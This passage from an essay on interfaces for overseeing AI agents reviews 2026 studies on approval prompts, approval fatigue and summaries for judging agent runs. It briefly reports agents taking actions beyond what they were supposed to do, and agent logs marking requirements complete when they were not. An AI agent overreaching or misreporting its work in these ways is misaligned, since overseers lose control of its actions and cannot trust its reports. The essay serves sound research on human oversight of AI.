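Most participants found the text and screenshots wordy or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. A better layout can help people find information faster. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about long agent runs using two interfaces that offered the same categories of information. With the new one, they were 74 seconds faster on questions about the files an agent had produced and 59 seconds faster on questions about how it had spent its time. They were also faster on three other kinds of question, but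 those differences were not statistically significant. The results fit Larkin and Simon's distinction between having information and being able to find it. But the participants knew from each question what to look for, and an operator who doesn't suspect that a price is an estimate won't search for its source.

### Approving single steps

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show only the name of a file to run, such as "setup.py", so a user who agrees permits whatever the file contains. The reports don't show how often people handle such prompts well, because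 people have no reason to report a harmless session.

Suppose an agent sends 300 approval prompts in a session, and three of them are for dangerous actions. Reviewing the prompts takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each, and a person who approves everything without reading will be right 99 percent of the time. People learn to ignore such prompts, just as they learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false.

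Even in experiments, people approve many actions that go beyond what an AI agent was supposed to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3 percent, in the human-in-the-loop condition and 46.1 percent in a condition labelled "AUTO". Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. That doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless, because the rules had already settled some cases and the remaining ones were not a representative sample. But in an analysis of the first 94 participants, the rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop condition did.

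A person who reads every word of a prompt can still lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a report and an hour later asks to email the report to a supplier. The request looks harmless unless the prompt also shows where the report's contents came from. The message "valve X is closed" posed the same problem in the control room.

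Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, whose work Faas and colleagues draw on, go further and distinguish approval from oversight. In their view, a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and routine approval provides no oversight. That may be too strict for rare and serious actions, such as a payment, where a single well-designed question could make someone think. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it, and whether they could later work out what had happened. A prompt with this information would be longer, so there would have to be fewer prompts.

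### Reviewing a summary

In a further study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text with citations linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
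|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People who wrongly trusted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that judgement because visiting the right website and searching for the right term look sensible even if the agent then misreads the page. The table is only suggestive, because each summary came with different questions and the gap between 39 and 65 percent amounts to about six judgements.

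The researchers then built a new interface around the specification and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The interface would therefore look like a clear success if it were judged by review time and user confidence.

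A larger study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), got a better result from a graph of the agent's steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed office tasks, such as sorting news articles into two groups. With only the chat window and its list of completed steps, they judged the outcome correctly in 7 of 23 sessions. When they could also open the graph and inspect each step's inputs and outputs, they were correct in 15 of 23 and remembered more of what the agent had done. Those who judged correctly had mostly compared several sources of evidence.

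Differences in the kind of error may explain why a graph helped here and a flowchart did poorly in the other study. Several of the faults Wu and colleagues used were structural, such as a missing check for duplicates or two groups sent to each other's destinations, and a graph makes these visible. It does less to reveal a wrong fact inside a step that looks normal, which was a common problem when agents answered questions from the web.

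However, every run in the graph study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100 percent. Researchers would have to include runs without errors to find out whether the graph improves judgement or merely makes people suspicious.

### What carries over from control rooms

Several older findings apply to agents with little change. Important events are easy to miss in a uniform list, as the estimated youth price was among dozens of ordinary actions. People have to read a log item by item and remember earlier entries to connect them. They also have to manage the interface, moving between the log, the screenshots and the browser. A summary doesn't always remove this work. Participants returned to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

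Ecological interface design is harder to transfer to AI systems. Its abstraction hierarchy depends on laws that hold whatever goes wrong, such as the conservation of energy in a heated tank. AI agents have no agreed model of this kind, and what an agent should do next cannot be calculated from an equation.

Some of an AI agent's tasks have constraints that a designer could display. Suppose 50 customer reviews arrive, 30 of them are already in a spreadsheet, and the agent's job is to add the new ones. The spreadsheet should grow by 20 rows. If it grows by 50, the agent has added duplicates, as one agent in the graph study did. Two bars showing expected and actual rows would work much like the mass-balance graphic. But a row count would not show whether the agent had correctly classified a review as positive or negative.

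A plant's purpose is also more stable than the goal of someone using an AI agent. Some of Magentic-UI's users changed their goals after seeing partial results, and one was satisfied with five of the six recipes that matched the request. A checklist written at the start would mark that result as a failure, and it might also tick off a requirement that no longer matters.

The evidence behind a display of an agent's work may also be less independent of the system being overseen. A tank's level sensor doesn't depend on the controller's reports, but a summary of an agent's work usually comes from the agent's own log, and another language model may write it. Wu and colleagues used a model to draw their graphs. They limited it to operations that matched recorded actions, which should make invented steps less likely, but they refined the method on the same tasks used in the study. In the specification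 study, the researchers wrote the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement if the log showed it as complete, even if the agent had not completed it. The tank display had a similar problem when software calculated the outflow from the other two readings instead of measuring it with a separate flow meter. For an agent, the equivalent of that meter is the shopping cart itself, or a list of files recorded by the operating system.

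Finally, plant operators have years to learn how their plant behaves, but an AI system can change overnight. The learning assistant began giving shorter explanations after the researchers revised its instructions in week 9. An interface could mark the date of each update on its trend plots, so an operator who sees a pass rate fall can check whether an update came just before.
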